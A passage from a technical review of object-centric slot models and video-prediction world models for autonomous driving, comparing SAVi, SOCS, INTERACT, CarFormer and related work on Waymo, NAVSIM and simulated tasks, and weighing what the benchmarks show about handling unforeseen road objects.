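Slot 2 has the remainder of each patch. The starting slots are random because, if both had started with the same numbers, each would have received half of every patch in every round, and they would never have separated.

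The procedure groups patches with similar features, much like a standard clustering method, so whether the groups match objects depends on the features. If a car's dark windscreen has very different features from its white body, the two can end up in different slots.

### Scoring the masks

Researchers score the masks against human labels, although they don't use those labels for training. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at every pair of pixels and checks whether the model and the labels agree that the two belong together or apart. If $R$ is the share of pairs on which they agree and $E$ is the share expected by chance, then

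$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R - E}{1 - E}$$

A perfect division scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. ARI-F, which some papers call FG-ARI, counts only pixels on labelled foreground objects, so the score doesn't drop when a mask spills from a car onto the road. In video, an object also has to keep the same slot from frame to frame.

Centre-of-mass error is the distance between the centre of a predicted mask and the centre of the labelled object, as a percentage of the image's diagonal. It measures tracking but is a poor measure of whether the mask has the right shape. In an image of 96 by 224 pixels, an error of 10% is about 24 pixels. If the camera's view is 50 degrees wide, a sideways error of that size is roughly 2 metres for an object 20 metres ahead, which is more than half the width of a lane.

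### From simple shapes to Waymo's streets

Locatello and colleagues' model scored an ARI-F of 98.8 out of 100 on rendered scenes of simple shapes. But it handles only single images, and when researchers ran it separately on each frame of a similar synthetic video, it scored 7.3 because it could assign the same object to a different slot in each frame.

*Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021) presents SAVi, which carries the slots from one frame to the next. For each frame, a corrector updates the slots with slot attention, and a predictor then estimates their values for the next frame. SAVi scored 92.8 on the synthetic video without hints about where the objects were.

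Videos with realistic textures were much harder to divide into objects. Kipf and colleagues made videos of scanned household objects in front of photographed backgrounds. When SAVi was trained to reconstruct these videos' pixels, its slots covered fixed patches or stripes of the image instead of following objects. The researchers then trained SAVi to predict optical flow, the movement of each pixel between frames, and initialised its slots with a box or point for each object in the first frame. With boxes, SAVi reached an ARI-F of 77.4. Flow estimated by another unsupervised network worked about as well as the true flow from the simulator.

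Optical flow is a good training target when a still camera films moving objects. From a moving car, the whole image moves, and a parked van moves with its background. *SAVi++* (Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues, 2022) therefore predicts depth instead, as $\log(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance that lidar measured at a pixel. The loss skips pixels without a lidar reading. Only training requires lidar, since the trained model works from camera images.

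Training on depth did not improve the original SAVi's results on Waymo's videos. Besides training on depth, SAVi++ has a larger image network and trains on randomly cropped frames, and all these changes improved its results on synthetic video with a moving camera.

SOCS, the model that Stocking and colleagues built at Wayve, needs neither lidar nor starting boxes. It takes eight frames from each of three cameras, along with each camera's position and direction. It forms its slots with a transformer instead of slot attention. The transformer processes patches from all 24 images and averages the results over time and camera, so the slots compete only in the decoder. The model compresses about half a million pixels into 21 slots of 32 numbers each.

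### Results on the Waymo Open Dataset

Stocking and colleagues tested SOCS on 208 sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset and compared it with earlier models. They based SOCS on a model called SIMONe.

| Model | Information beyond video, as listed | ARI-F | Centre-of-mass error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVi | None | Not reported | 21.5% |
| SOCS without camera position | None | 0.237 | 9.8% |
| SOCS | Camera position | 0.253 | 9.6% |
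| SIMONe, adapted to predict depth | Depth | Not reported | 7.4% |
| SAVi++ | Depth | Not reported | 6.9% |
| SAVi++ with starting boxes | Depth and boxes | Not reported | 4.4% |

Although SOCS learned from ordinary video without any depth measurements, it came fairly close to SAVi++. Without camera position, it divided the scene less well, and its ARI-F fell from 0.253 to 0.237, though the centre-of-mass error rose only slightly. Even the higher score is only about a quarter of the way from chance (0) to a perfect division (1).

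The comparison with SAVi is less reliable because the two models were scored differently. SAVi's 21.5% comes from Elsayed and colleagues' table, where the models apparently did start from boxes. Each object is then scored against the slot that received its box, even if that slot later drifts away. SOCS was scored more leniently, with software pairing each object with a nearby mask centre afterwards. But SOCS was at a disadvantage on object size, because Stocking and colleagues scored objects down to 0.05% of the frame, while Elsayed and colleagues discarded boxes that covered 0.5% or less.

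The best error, 4.4%, is also only slightly lower than the 5.0% from simply copying the first frame's boxes into every later frame. A version of SAVi++ trained on human-drawn boxes had an error of 1.1%. SAVi++ did learn to track, but over ten frames the starting boxes account for much of its accuracy.

Stocking and colleagues don't report a comparable baseline for a model without starting boxes, but a simple grid gives a rough one. If a 96 by 224 image is divided into 21 squares, each 32 pixels wide, a randomly chosen point lies on average 12 pixels from the centre of its square, or 5% of the image's diagonal. SOCS had a harder task than this grid, because its slots had to cover three cameras and the pairing didn't let two objects share a slot. Even so, an error of 9.6% is weak evidence by itself that the slots found objects. The example images are more convincing because they show masks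 staying on the same vehicles and pedestrians across frames and cameras, although the researchers chose which images to show.

Low resolution probably accounts for some of the error, since Waymo's original images are 1,920 pixels wide and SOCS received images only 224 pixels wide. When Elsayed and colleagues doubled the height and width of SAVi++'s images, its error with starting boxes fell from 4.4% to 3.9%.

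### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

Pixel colours are a poor guide to object boundaries. An early version of SOCS put car bodies and windscreens in different slots and missed objects coloured like their background. Stocking and colleagues traced this to the decoder, which could predict only one colour per slot at each pixel. Near the edge of a windscreen, a pixel might be either dark or white, and the model could represent both possibilities only by using two slots. Allowing each slot three possible colours per pixel raised ARI-F from 0.193 to 0.253.

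DINOSAUR changes the training target, so that its slots have to reconstruct the features that DINO, the network trained on unlabelled images, computes for each patch. Two parts of one car tend to have similar features even when their colours differ, so they are easier to store in one slot. *QASA* (2026) credits this change with helping slot models work on real images.

The pretrained image network normally has to stay fixed, because its features are both the input and the target. If training could change the network, it could make all the features identical, and the slots would rebuild them perfectly without dividing anything. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025), Tian, Yang and colleagues list the need to keep the network fixed as one of two main limits of slot attention, along with its sensitivity to superficial features. In *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024),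 Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues get around this limit by training one copy of the network and keeping another unchanged to supply the targets.

Didolkar and colleagues also tested how well slot models transfer to eight image collections, none of them from driving. Models trained on everyday photographs worked reasonably well on unfamiliar collections, but DINOSAUR's scores stopped improving at around 16,000 training images. One of the main arguments for learning without labels is that a fleet can collect almost unlimited video. This result weakens that argument, because more video may help only if the models also improve.

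VideoSAUR applies feature rebuilding to video, and SlotContrast, from 2025, adds training that keeps each object in the same slot over time. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna et al., 2026) compared the two on a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. VideoSAUR spread single objects over several slots and mixed them with the background, while SlotContrast gave the agent, the block and the goal one slot each. This is clear progress, but three things on a plain surface are far simpler than a street. The Waymo results from 2022 and 2023 are more relevant to driving.

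### Split objects and shared slots

When SOCS failed on Waymo's driving video, it typically split one object across several slots or used one slot for several unrelated things. Stocking and colleagues found that adding slots didn't stop the sharing and could make the splitting worse.

Covering two objects with one slot seems more dangerous than splitting one object across several. If one slot covers two pedestrians on opposite pavements, the centre of its mask lies in the road, where nobody is standing, and a single estimate of motion can't describe both a person stepping off the kerb and another walking away. Software could separate the two regions of the mask because they don't touch, but this wouldn't work for two people side by side. A bus split into three slots is easier to handle, since the planner can still avoid all three parts.

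With a fixed number of slots, some objects will have to share, because three cameras on a busy street can easily show more than 21 vehicles, people, trees and buildings. Slot attention can run with a different number of slots after training, but someone still has to choose that number. Didolkar and colleagues set it separately for each collection of images, to match how many objects the collection was likely to contain. A car can't set it in advance for the next junction. *QASA* adapts the number of slots automatically but doesn't guarantee that each slot holds one object. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, likewise caution that a slot in their model may cover several objects, part of an object or some background.

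There may also be no single correct way to divide a scene. Stocking and colleagues ask whether a person riding a bike should count as one object or two. One object is enough to predict where the bike and rider will be a second later. Once the rider gets off, two would be better, and a raised arm may matter separately because it signals a turn. Kipf and colleagues saw the same ambiguity with a pair of green toy fists, which SAVi tracked as one object when given a single starting box around both and as two objects when given two boxes. This flexibility is useful only if something else in the car can choose the boxes.

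Stocking and colleagues hope that learning to drive will settle such questions, because the model would learn the divisions that help it choose a path. As a first step, they also trained SOCS to use its slots to predict the car's movement over the next 1.6 seconds. The extra task hardly changed the scores (ARI-F was 0.253 with it and 0.257 without it), so there is no sign yet that it improves the division.

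Dividing a scene also doesn't identify the obstacles in it. SOCS has to account for the whole image, so its slots cover walls and shadows as well as cars. A planner that received only these masks couldn't determine which ones cover things the car could safely drive over.

### Have segmentation models overtaken slots?

Segment Anything (SAM) is a promptable segmentation model: it outlines whatever a user marks with a point or a box. It can also outline everything in a picture without assigning categories. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) that such models have largely solved the problem of separating objects, and that researchers should spend less effort on slots.

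They tested SAM and a similar model, HQES, on synthetic images of scanned objects. The table also gives mean best overlap, which finds the best-fitting mask for each object and measures how much of their combined area the two share. Unlike ARI-F, this score falls when masks spill into the background.

| Model | ARI-F, 3–10 objects | Overlap, 3–10 objects | ARI-F, 11–23 objects | Overlap, 11–23 objects |
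|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion (slots) | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR (slots) | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuned DINOSAUR (slots) | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES (segmentation) | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM (segmentation) | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

In the more crowded scenes, the segmentation models' overlap was more than twice that of the best slot model. HQES achieved this after training on 151,000 images, compared with SAM's 11 million, so a huge dataset isn't essential.

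Part of SAM's advantage comes from other differences between the models. When Didolkar and colleagues gave SAM a smaller image network and a fixed number of masks, making it more like a slot model, it scored below the unsupervised models on many of their eight datasets. The full version, which can draw as many masks as a scene needs, did best on all but one. A variable number of masks is an advantage for a car, but a larger network needs more computing power.

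SAM and HQES both learned from large collections of object outlines, so they aren't unsupervised. But the outlines don't limit them to a list of categories, so they avoid the closed-set problem better than an ordinary detector does. A company that wants to find strange objects has little reason to require an unsupervised model.

Slots may still have an advantage over masks because each slot is a compact description that a model can carry through time and use to predict what the object will do, whereas a mask only marks where the object is. To get a compact description from a mask, Rubinstein and colleagues cut out the masked object and run it through an image network, which produces a vector. They found little evidence that slot models learn from fewer examples. Their approach still has difficulty choosing the relevant object from many masks, and they tested it on still images, not on traffic.

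### Do any of the tests isolate unforeseen objects?

Slot models could in principle suit unforeseen objects very well, because they don't have categories. In *Learning 3D object-centric representation through prediction*, Day, Arora and colleagues (2024) point out that infants learn to perceive objects without knowing their names. Their network learns to separate objects by predicting the next image from the previous two and the camera's movement. However, they tested it in virtual scenes, and the main version assumes that objects are rigid, which people and animals are not.

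When Kipf and colleagues tested SAVi on videos with scanned objects absent from training, its scores hardly changed. When the backgrounds were new too, the scores fell by less than 2 points. This is encouraging, but SAVi started with a box around each object, so it didn't have to discover the objects itself. The test also used only rigid, moving objects.

In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021), Dittadi, Papa and colleagues gave one object in a scene an unfamiliar colour, texture or shape. The models they tested mostly still performed well. When they changed the whole scene, for example by cropping it or adding objects, the results varied much more between models. On a road, an unforeseen object may well appear in unfamiliar surroundings, in bad light or behind other traffic.

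The Waymo scores can't fill this gap. SOCS's ARI-F covers only labelled vehicles and pedestrians, so it would be the same whether the model gave a mattress in the lane its own slot or grouped it with the road. Cyclists are the closest to a rare category in Elsayed and colleagues' results, making up 275 of about 17,700 labelled objects. SAVi++ tracked them with an error of 1.9%, compared with 4.2% for cars. But the training videos came from the same dataset, so cyclists were hardly new to the model, and it again had starting boxes.

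For a proper test, researchers would use road video with labelled strange objects, such as ladders and loose cargo, and keep similar objects out of the training data. They would give the model no starting boxes. They would also have to check that each object had its own slot, because a slot model assigns every pixel to some slot and would therefore cover a ladder even if it hadn't separated the ladder from its surroundings.

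## Do object-centred dynamics models make driving safer?

A planner needs to estimate where objects are and where they will be. An object-centred dynamics model takes the slots from the last few video frames and predicts the slots of later frames. In 2026, one such model raised a planner's average score on a driving benchmark by 1.3 points out of 100. But none of the main experiments has tested whether these models help a car avoid objects or respond to actions that were missing from its training data.

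### One rule for every object

Instead of learning how whole pictures change, these models learn one rule and apply it to every slot. In simplified form,

$$s_i^{t+1} = s_i^t + g\big(s_i^t,\ \{s_j^t\}_{j \neq i}\big)$$

where $s_i^t$ is the slot of object $i$ at time $t$, and $g$ is a network that calculates how the slot will change, given its current value and the other slots.

Object-centred dynamics models could help with new combinations of familiar objects. Suppose a street has five objects, each belonging to one of 20 kinds. There are 42,504 possible combinations of kinds, but only 210 possible pairs. If objects influence each other mainly in pairs, a model that has learned how cyclists behave near buses and how buses behave near horses could predict a scene with all three, even if no training video showed them together. Researchers call this compositional generalisation.

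The same reasoning might extend to new objects. A sofa that slides off a trailer has a position, size and speed, as a car does, so a rule learned from cars might predict the sofa's path for the next second.

But the argument is weaker for new objects than for new combinations. The network $g$ also learned from examples, and a sofa's slot may be unlike any in its training data. Much of what determines an object's movement is also invisible, such as its weight or what a child wants to do next. Finally, if the slot model groups the sofa with the road, the sofa has no slot of its own, so the dynamics model can't predict its movement separately.

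### Rolling slots forward

SlotFormer, a model that Wu, Dvornik and colleagues (2022), in *SlotFormer*, developed for synthetic video, predicts slots in a loop:

1. A slot model trained beforehand, usually SAVi, turns each observed frame into $N$ slots.
2. A transformer takes the slots from all these frames together. Each slot carries a marker for its time but none for its place in the list, so the order of the objects makes no difference.
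3. The transformer outputs $N$ slots for the next frame.
4. The software adds these slots to the input and repeats the process.

Training needs no labels, because the slot model extracts the slots to be predicted from the real later frames. On CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding simple shapes, the masks decoded from SlotFormer's predictions overlapped with the true objects by 30%, compared with 24% for the better of two other models.

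For this test, Wu and colleagues removed clips in which new objects entered during the predicted period. On a road, a child who steps out from behind a van is such an object. SlotFormer takes in $N$ slots and predicts $N$ slots, so it could represent the child only if a slot were free, and the earlier frames may contain no sign that one is needed.

*Object-Centric Video Prediction via Decoupling of Object Dynamics and Interactions* (Villar-Corrales, Wahdan and Behnke, 2023) describes a similar model, OCVP, which uses one attention step to compare each slot with its own past and another to compare the slots within a frame. On synthetic videos with up to ten objects, the overlap between predicted and true masks was 58.8%, compared with 58.5% for a SlotFormer-style transformer, so separating the two steps made little difference.

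Errors grow as the loop repeats, because each prediction becomes part of the next input. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that it helps to train the model on its own imperfect predictions. When they trained it on the correct slots at every step instead, image quality over 25 predicted frames fell from 30.9 to 27.7 decibels. But a model trained on its own predictions still drifts. *MOSH-WM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows a SlotFormer prediction that matches the first future frame well, then gradually gets the objects' positions and colours wrong over 30 frames. The paper's own model calculates each object's position from its mask, and its average position error was 15% lower. At ten frames per second, 30 frames would cover only three seconds of driving.

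### Adding the car's action

A car's own movement changes everything its camera records. If a pedestrian looks larger in the next frame, she may have walked towards the car, or the car may have driven towards her. A dynamics model can separate the two if it also receives the car's action $a^t$:

$$s_i^{t+1} = s_i^t + g\big(s_i^t,\ \{s_j^t\}_{j \neq i},\ a^t\big)$$

A planner can then run the same scene forward once with "brake" and once with "continue", and compare the results.

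SlotFormer's developers tried a simple version of this on PHYRE, a set of 2D puzzles in which the player places a red ball so that a green ball touches a target. The software predicted the outcomes of 10,000 placements and tried the most promising ones first. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) instead give the transformer the action alongside the slots at every step. Their agent did better than earlier ones in Safety Gym, a simulator in which a robot with a forward-facing camera has to reach goals and avoid obstacles. They note that most earlier agents of this kind were not designed for objects that appear or disappear.

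Nazirjonov and colleagues use a more thorough search. Their planner draws 300 sequences of actions, rolls the slots forward under each one, and keeps the 30 sequences that end closest to the goal. It then draws new sequences around those 30, for 30 rounds in total. The distance to the goal is

$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat{z}_k - z_{k,\text{goal}} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{z}_k$ is the predicted value of slot $k$ and $z_{k,\text{goal}}$ is its value in a picture of the finished task.

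This is harder to do on a road, where there is no picture of the finished task. The planner has to reject futures in which the car hits something, but a slot is a list of numbers without names or units. Another component has to convert the predicted slots into an estimate of danger, and that usually requires some supervision.

### CarFormer's simulated streets

Hamdan and Güney (2024) describe their system, *CarFormer*, as the first to drive with slots. It drives in the simulator CARLA, and its main input is an overhead map instead of camera video. The map covers about 38 by 38 metres around the car and has eight layers, each marking one class of thing, such as road or vehicles. The simulator draws the map without errors.

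SAVi divides the map into 30 slots. A transformer takes these slots, the car's speed, its route and a flag for red lights, then outputs the next points on the car's path. It learns by imitating an expert driver in the simulator and by predicting the slots four steps ahead.

On Longest6, a test with long routes in six simulated towns, CarFormer achieved a driving score of 74.9 out of 100. This score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions, such as collisions. CarFormer scored higher than its main rival, PlanT, which receives the exact position, size, heading and speed of every vehicle. CarFormer also completed more of the route on average (92.9% versus 87.0%), and its results varied less between runs.

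However, CarFormer's infraction score was worse than PlanT's. Hamdan and Güney attribute this to CarFormer driving further, which is plausible, since a car that gets stuck has fewer chances to hit anything. The result shows that slots helped the car get further, but not that they made it safer than exact attributes did.

Training CarFormer to predict the future does seem to have made it safer. Without the forecasting task, its driving score fell from 74.9 to 57.3, and its infraction score fell from 0.79 to 0.63 (1 means no infractions). PlanT also trains on a forecasting task, so this benefit probably doesn't depend on slots.

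The simulator's map depends on known object classes. A mattress belongs to none of the eight, so it doesn't appear on any layer and no slot can represent it. Hamdan and Güney also gave each vehicle its own colour, using the simulator's identity numbers. They enlarged every vehicle smaller than a typical car because SAVi often missed motorbikes and bicycles. With seven slots and no enlargement, the driving score was only 48.2.

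A real car would need another network to draw the map, and that network would usually learn from labelled examples. Hamdan and Güney acknowledge that such networks aren't yet accurate enough for extracting slots in city traffic. They suggest that slots may generalise to objects other than vehicles but didn't test this.

### INTERACT's three training stages

In *INTERACT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to learn slots from real front-camera video. The first two of the three training stages use no human labels.

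The first stage divides the video into slots. DINOv2, an image network trained without labels and kept frozen, turns each frame into features for 1,369 patches. Slot attention groups these features into seven slots of 128 numbers each, starting from the previous frame's slots. The model must then use the slots to rebuild the features, predict which patches match between neighbouring frames, and reproduce a compressed version of the picture.

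The second stage infers the car's actions from the video. V-JEPA 2, another frozen network, provides features for two seconds of past video and four seconds of future video. The model compares the two and summarises the change in three codes, one each from lists of 32, 64 and 128. Chen and colleagues call this summary a latent action. The model uses it to help rebuild the future features and predict the slots four seconds ahead. The three codes hold only 18 bits, too few to store the whole future scene, so they have to capture the main changes, which usually come from the car's own movement.

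Chen and colleagues tested how well a small network could estimate that movement from the codes. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.9 metres in displacement and 2.0 metres per second in speed change, and its error in heading was 0.95 radians, or about 54 degrees. The codes therefore seem to describe steering poorly, although the right turns shown in the paper have similar codes.

The dynamics model predicts the slots four seconds ahead in a single step, so it avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts frame by frame.

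The third stage trains the planner, this time with supervision. The planner proposes 64 paths, each with a latent action, seven future slots and a confidence score. As in many forecasting models, training corrects only the path closest to the recorded one. It also moves that path's latent action and slots towards the values the frozen model calculates from the real future video. On the road, the planner would take the path with the highest confidence.

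Each recording contains only one future, so this training never compares the slots attached to the other 63 paths with a real outcome. If one of those paths cuts in front of a cyclist, the recording can't show how the cyclist would have reacted. In the paper's examples, the slots attached to rejected paths show the distance to the vehicle ahead shrinking, which is plausible, but these are selected scenes.

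### How NAVSIM scores a path

Chen and colleagues tested their planner mainly on NAVSIM, a benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced. The planner receives the sensor data for one moment and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score for each path is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

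NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable surface. EP measures the car's progress compared with what a rule-based planner could safely achieve, TTC measures whether it keeps a safe time gap to a possible collision, and C measures comfort. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and papers multiply the result by 100.

A path that makes half the possible progress but is otherwise perfect scores 79. An at-fault collision with a moving vehicle reduces the score to 0, while hitting a static object carries a smaller penalty (*MORE*, 2026). Human drivers score 94.8 on average.

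*S2Planner* (2026) cautions that the score covers one proposed path against a fixed future, not extended driving among people who react to the car.

A planner can score highly on NAVSIM without reacting to the traffic in front of it. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) at Bosch replaced the camera images of the tested scene with stored features from earlier drives past the same place, which could show the road layout but not the current traffic. The planner still scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. The same change hurt the planner's performance much more on Bench2Drive, where the car drives longer routes and the planner receives new sensor data after each step.

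### A gain of 1.3 points

Chen and colleagues used a smaller planner with 16 candidate paths and added each part of INTERACT separately to measure its effect.

| Parts added to the planner | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9 |
| Current slots | 91.3 |
| Current slots and latent actions | 91.6 |
| Current slots and future slots | 92.0 |
| All three | 92.2 |

Current slots alone added only 0.4 points. Future slots added another 0.7, so predicting how the scene will change seems more useful than dividing it into objects.

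The division into objects may still matter for those predictions. The planner scored 92.0 when it learned to predict future slots and 91.5 when it learned to predict future DINOv2 features. Leaving the car's action out of the slot predictions reduced the full score from 92.2 to 91.9. The paper gives one figure per setting and does not report the variation between training runs, so differences of a few tenths could be partly due to chance.

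Some of the gain also came from staying on the drivable surface, which has little to do with other road users. That score rose from 97.6 to 98.4, while the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.9 to 99.3. Löwens and colleagues' planner could stay on the drivable surface almost as well from memory as with cameras.

The full model, with 64 candidate paths and extra unlabelled video, scored 93.8. The best rival in Chen and colleagues' table, DrivoR from *Driving on Registers* (2026), scored 93.7 without slots. INTERACT avoided collisions slightly better than DrivoR but made slightly less progress. Löwens and colleagues also list RAP-DINO, a planner missing from INTERACT's table, at 93.8. RAP-DINO had about ten times as much training data, according to *Driving on Registers*.

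INTERACT's appendix gives two scores for the 64-path model, 93.8 in the text and 93.5 in the table beside it, possibly because the version in the table didn't use the extra video. With either score, slots improved this planner but didn't put it clearly ahead of planners that don't use them.

### Do the training targets need annotations?

INTERACT's slots and latent actions need no labels, but its best scores depend on a planner that uses annotated data. The planner is trained to match its confidence score for each path to the score NAVSIM would give that path. *FlowR2A* (2026) explains that NAVSIM's data include map elements and tracks of the surrounding road users, which the simulator needs to check for collisions and departures from the road.

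Chen and colleagues also trained a version without these scores, in which the planner learned its confidence in each path only from how close that path came to the human driver's. The 16-path planner scored 90.2 without slots and latent actions and 91.6 with them. This 1.4-point gain is about the same as before, so it doesn't depend on the annotated targets, although the 93.8 result does use them.

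### Harder scenes from a displaced car

Chen and colleagues' appendix also reports a harder test, navhard. Its first stage uses difficult real scenes. In the second stage, software generates views from positions off the recorded path, and the planner has to recover (*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, 2026). The final score is the product of the results from the two stages, which is partly why the numbers are so low.

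INTERACT scored 48.1 and the next best planner in the table, GuideFlow, scored 46.7. In the second stage, INTERACT was better at avoiding collisions (93.0 against 87.3) but worse at staying on the drivable surface (85.7 against 92.3). DrivoR isn't in the table. Chen and colleagues don't report INTERACT's navhard score without slots, so it's unclear whether slots or another part of the design made it more robust.

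The INTERACT paper did check the slots on ordinary NAVSIM scenes, using 29,846 tracks of vehicles and pedestrians. On average, the best-matching slot covered 72% of an object's area, and the object kept the same main slot in 86% of frames, compared with 44% expected by chance. The check left out very small and heavily obscured objects. Neighbouring vehicles could also share a slot, which is to be expected with only seven slots for a whole street. INTERACT's planner still receives the features of every patch, so it may still have information about an object without its own slot.

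### New colours and new shapes

Nazirjonov and colleagues tested more directly whether better slots lead to better plans. They used two simulated environments, neither involving driving: PushT, the task with the T-shaped block, and OGBench-Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube.

They kept the planner and the design of the dynamics model the same and varied only slot quality. In PushT, planning success rose with slot quality (the correlation with ARI-F was 0.96), then levelled off once the slots were good. The planner succeeded in 84.7% of trials with the best slots, compared with 74.7% with the messier slots from VideoSAUR.

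In OGBench-Cube, the link between slot quality and success soon disappeared, probably because the large robot arm dominates the slot score while the small cube barely affects it. Large objects on a street could distort a slot score in the same way.

The model could also plan well without good slots. With VideoSAUR's slots, it succeeded 85.3% of the time when it was given the agent's position and trained to predict some slots from the others.

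The researchers then changed colours in PushT after training, and the slot-based planner kept the highest success rate. DINO-WM, a planner that predicts patch features without dividing them into objects, was nearly as robust. LeWM, a planner that learned its features from scratch, did far worse. The slot-based planner and DINO-WM both use frozen pretrained features, which probably account for most of the robustness.

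Every model failed when the object's shape in PushT changed, for example from a T to an L. A new shape moves differently when pushed, so the rule learned from the old shape no longer applied. This is evidence against the hope that rules learned from familiar objects will carry over to new ones. But the failure may be less relevant to driving, because cars are meant to avoid contact, and predicting that a sofa will keep sliding is easier than predicting how it will spin when hit.

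### What each experiment tests

The claim that object-centred models make driving safer could mean that the car plans better on average, that it copes with changed scenes, or that it safely handles objects that were not in its training data. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

| Experiment | Better average planning | Robustness to changed scenes | Safe handling of unforeseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
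| SlotFormer | Tested on 2D puzzles | Not tested | Not tested |
| OCVP | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| CarFormer | Tested in a driving simulator with an error-free map | Not tested separately | Not tested; the map omits unlisted objects |
| INTERACT, standard NAVSIM test | Tested on recorded road scenes | Not tested | Not tested |
| INTERACT, navhard | Tested on difficult road scenes | Tested with the car displaced | Not tested |
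| Nazirjonov and colleagues | Tested on pushing and moving blocks | Tested with new colours, sizes, shapes, lighting and camera angles | Not tested on roads; every model failed on new shapes |

Like a crash rate, a NAVSIM average can hide failures with rare objects. The standard test has about 12,000 scenes. Suppose one in 1,000 contained a strange object and the planner hit every one. Even if each collision reduced the scene's score to zero, the planner's average would fall by less than 0.1 points, which is about the size of INTERACT's lead over DrivoR.

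The real drop would probably be smaller, because a ladder or mattress lying in the lane is a static object, and hitting one carries the lighter penalty. If the dataset's annotations omit the ladder, the simulator doesn't include it, so a path through the ladder loses no points for a collision.

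## What can a car gain from predicting future video?

A model can learn how traffic moves by predicting future video frames, or features of those frames, without dividing the scene into objects. The recording provides the correct answers. Developers use such models to pretrain planners, raise an alarm when a prediction fails, and generate rare events for training and testing.

The evidence so far is strongest for pretraining, though it comes only from benchmarks. Prediction error detects bad weather better than it detects danger. Nobody seems to have publicly measured whether generated events make cars safer on real roads.

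### The best guess can be impossible

A camera that records ten frames a second supplies 36,000 training targets an hour without human labeling. At the Cityscapes rate of an hour and a half per image, people would need 54,000 hours to outline everything in those frames. But a model learns less from each of these targets than from an outlined image, because it can predict a frame a tenth of a second ahead fairly well by copying the last one. Predicting several seconds ahead requires knowledge of how things move, and what happens that far ahead is often uncertain.

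Squared error, a common training loss for images, handles this uncertainty badly. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb (position 0) will step back to −1 or into the road to +1, with equal chance. If the model guesses $g$, its expected error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(g+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(g-1)^2 = g^2 + 1$$

This is smallest at $g = 0$, where the pedestrian will never be. A guess of +1 would be right half the time, but its expected error is 2, twice as large. In a video, the guess with the smallest expected error is a blurred frame with a half-transparent pedestrian in both places.

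The problem is worst for rare actions. If the pedestrian steps back nine times out of ten, the best guess under squared error is −0.8, and a planner given only this guess would have little reason to slow down. Under absolute error, the best guess is −1, which leaves out the possibility of a step into the road.

### Keeping both futures

A model with a latent variable takes a random number $z$ along with the past frames $c$. In the example, a negative $z$ could produce the step back and a positive $z$ the step forward. During training, one network estimates $z$ with access to the real future $x$, and another estimates it from the past alone. The loss is

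$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x, c)}\big[\log p(x \mid z, c)\big] + \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, c)\,\|\,p(z \mid c)\big)$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of the future. The second penalizes differences between the two estimates of $z$, so that the second network can produce plausible values while the car is driving. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (Hu, 2022) used probabilistic models and images from a car's surround cameras to predict several possible paths for other road users.

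A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps. It is also trained with squared error, but its output doesn't have to be blurred. Suppose noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has moved the pedestrian's position to $y$. The best estimate of the true position is $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. Early on, with $\sigma = 2$ and $y = 0.5$, this is 0.12, close to the useless average. Once $\sigma$ has fallen to 0.5, the same $y$ gives 0.96. The estimate gradually moves toward one future, and different starting noise can lead to the other.

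With discrete tokens, a compressor turns each frame into codes from a fixed list, and a transformer predicts the codes one after another, as a language model predicts words. The transformer can give "pedestrian on the left" and "pedestrian on the right" 50% each, then draw one at random. Later codes depend on earlier ones, so the rest of the pedestrian appears on the same side. Although the list is fixed, its codes represent image fragments rather than kinds of object, so a model may be able to assemble an unfamiliar object from familiar fragments.

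All three methods learn their probabilities from recordings, so they give rare behaviour little weight, as ordinary forecasters do.

### V-JEPA 2 predicts features

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, avoid pixels altogether. Their software cuts a video clip into small patches and hides some of them. An encoder turns the visible patches into features, and a predictor estimates the features of the hidden ones. Training minimises

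$$\big\lVert P(m, E(x)) - \text{sg}\big(\bar{E}(y)\big) \big\rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the clip with patches missing, $y$ is the full clip, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $m$ marks the hidden positions. The target comes from $\bar{E}$, a slow-moving average of the encoder, and "sg" means that training can't adjust the target to make it easier to predict. As in DINO's training, such precautions stop the network from producing the same output for every clip. The hidden patches don't have to come from later frames, so the model learns to fill gaps as well as to forecast.

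Assran and colleagues argue that a model can predict a moving object's path but not the position of every leaf on a tree. A pixel loss penalises errors in every leaf, but features can omit that detail.

This reduces the averaging problem without solving it. The loss is an absolute error and the predictor gives one answer, so it can't represent both possibilities when a pedestrian might step either way. The loss also has no term for danger, so nothing guarantees that the features retain information about a small piece of debris.

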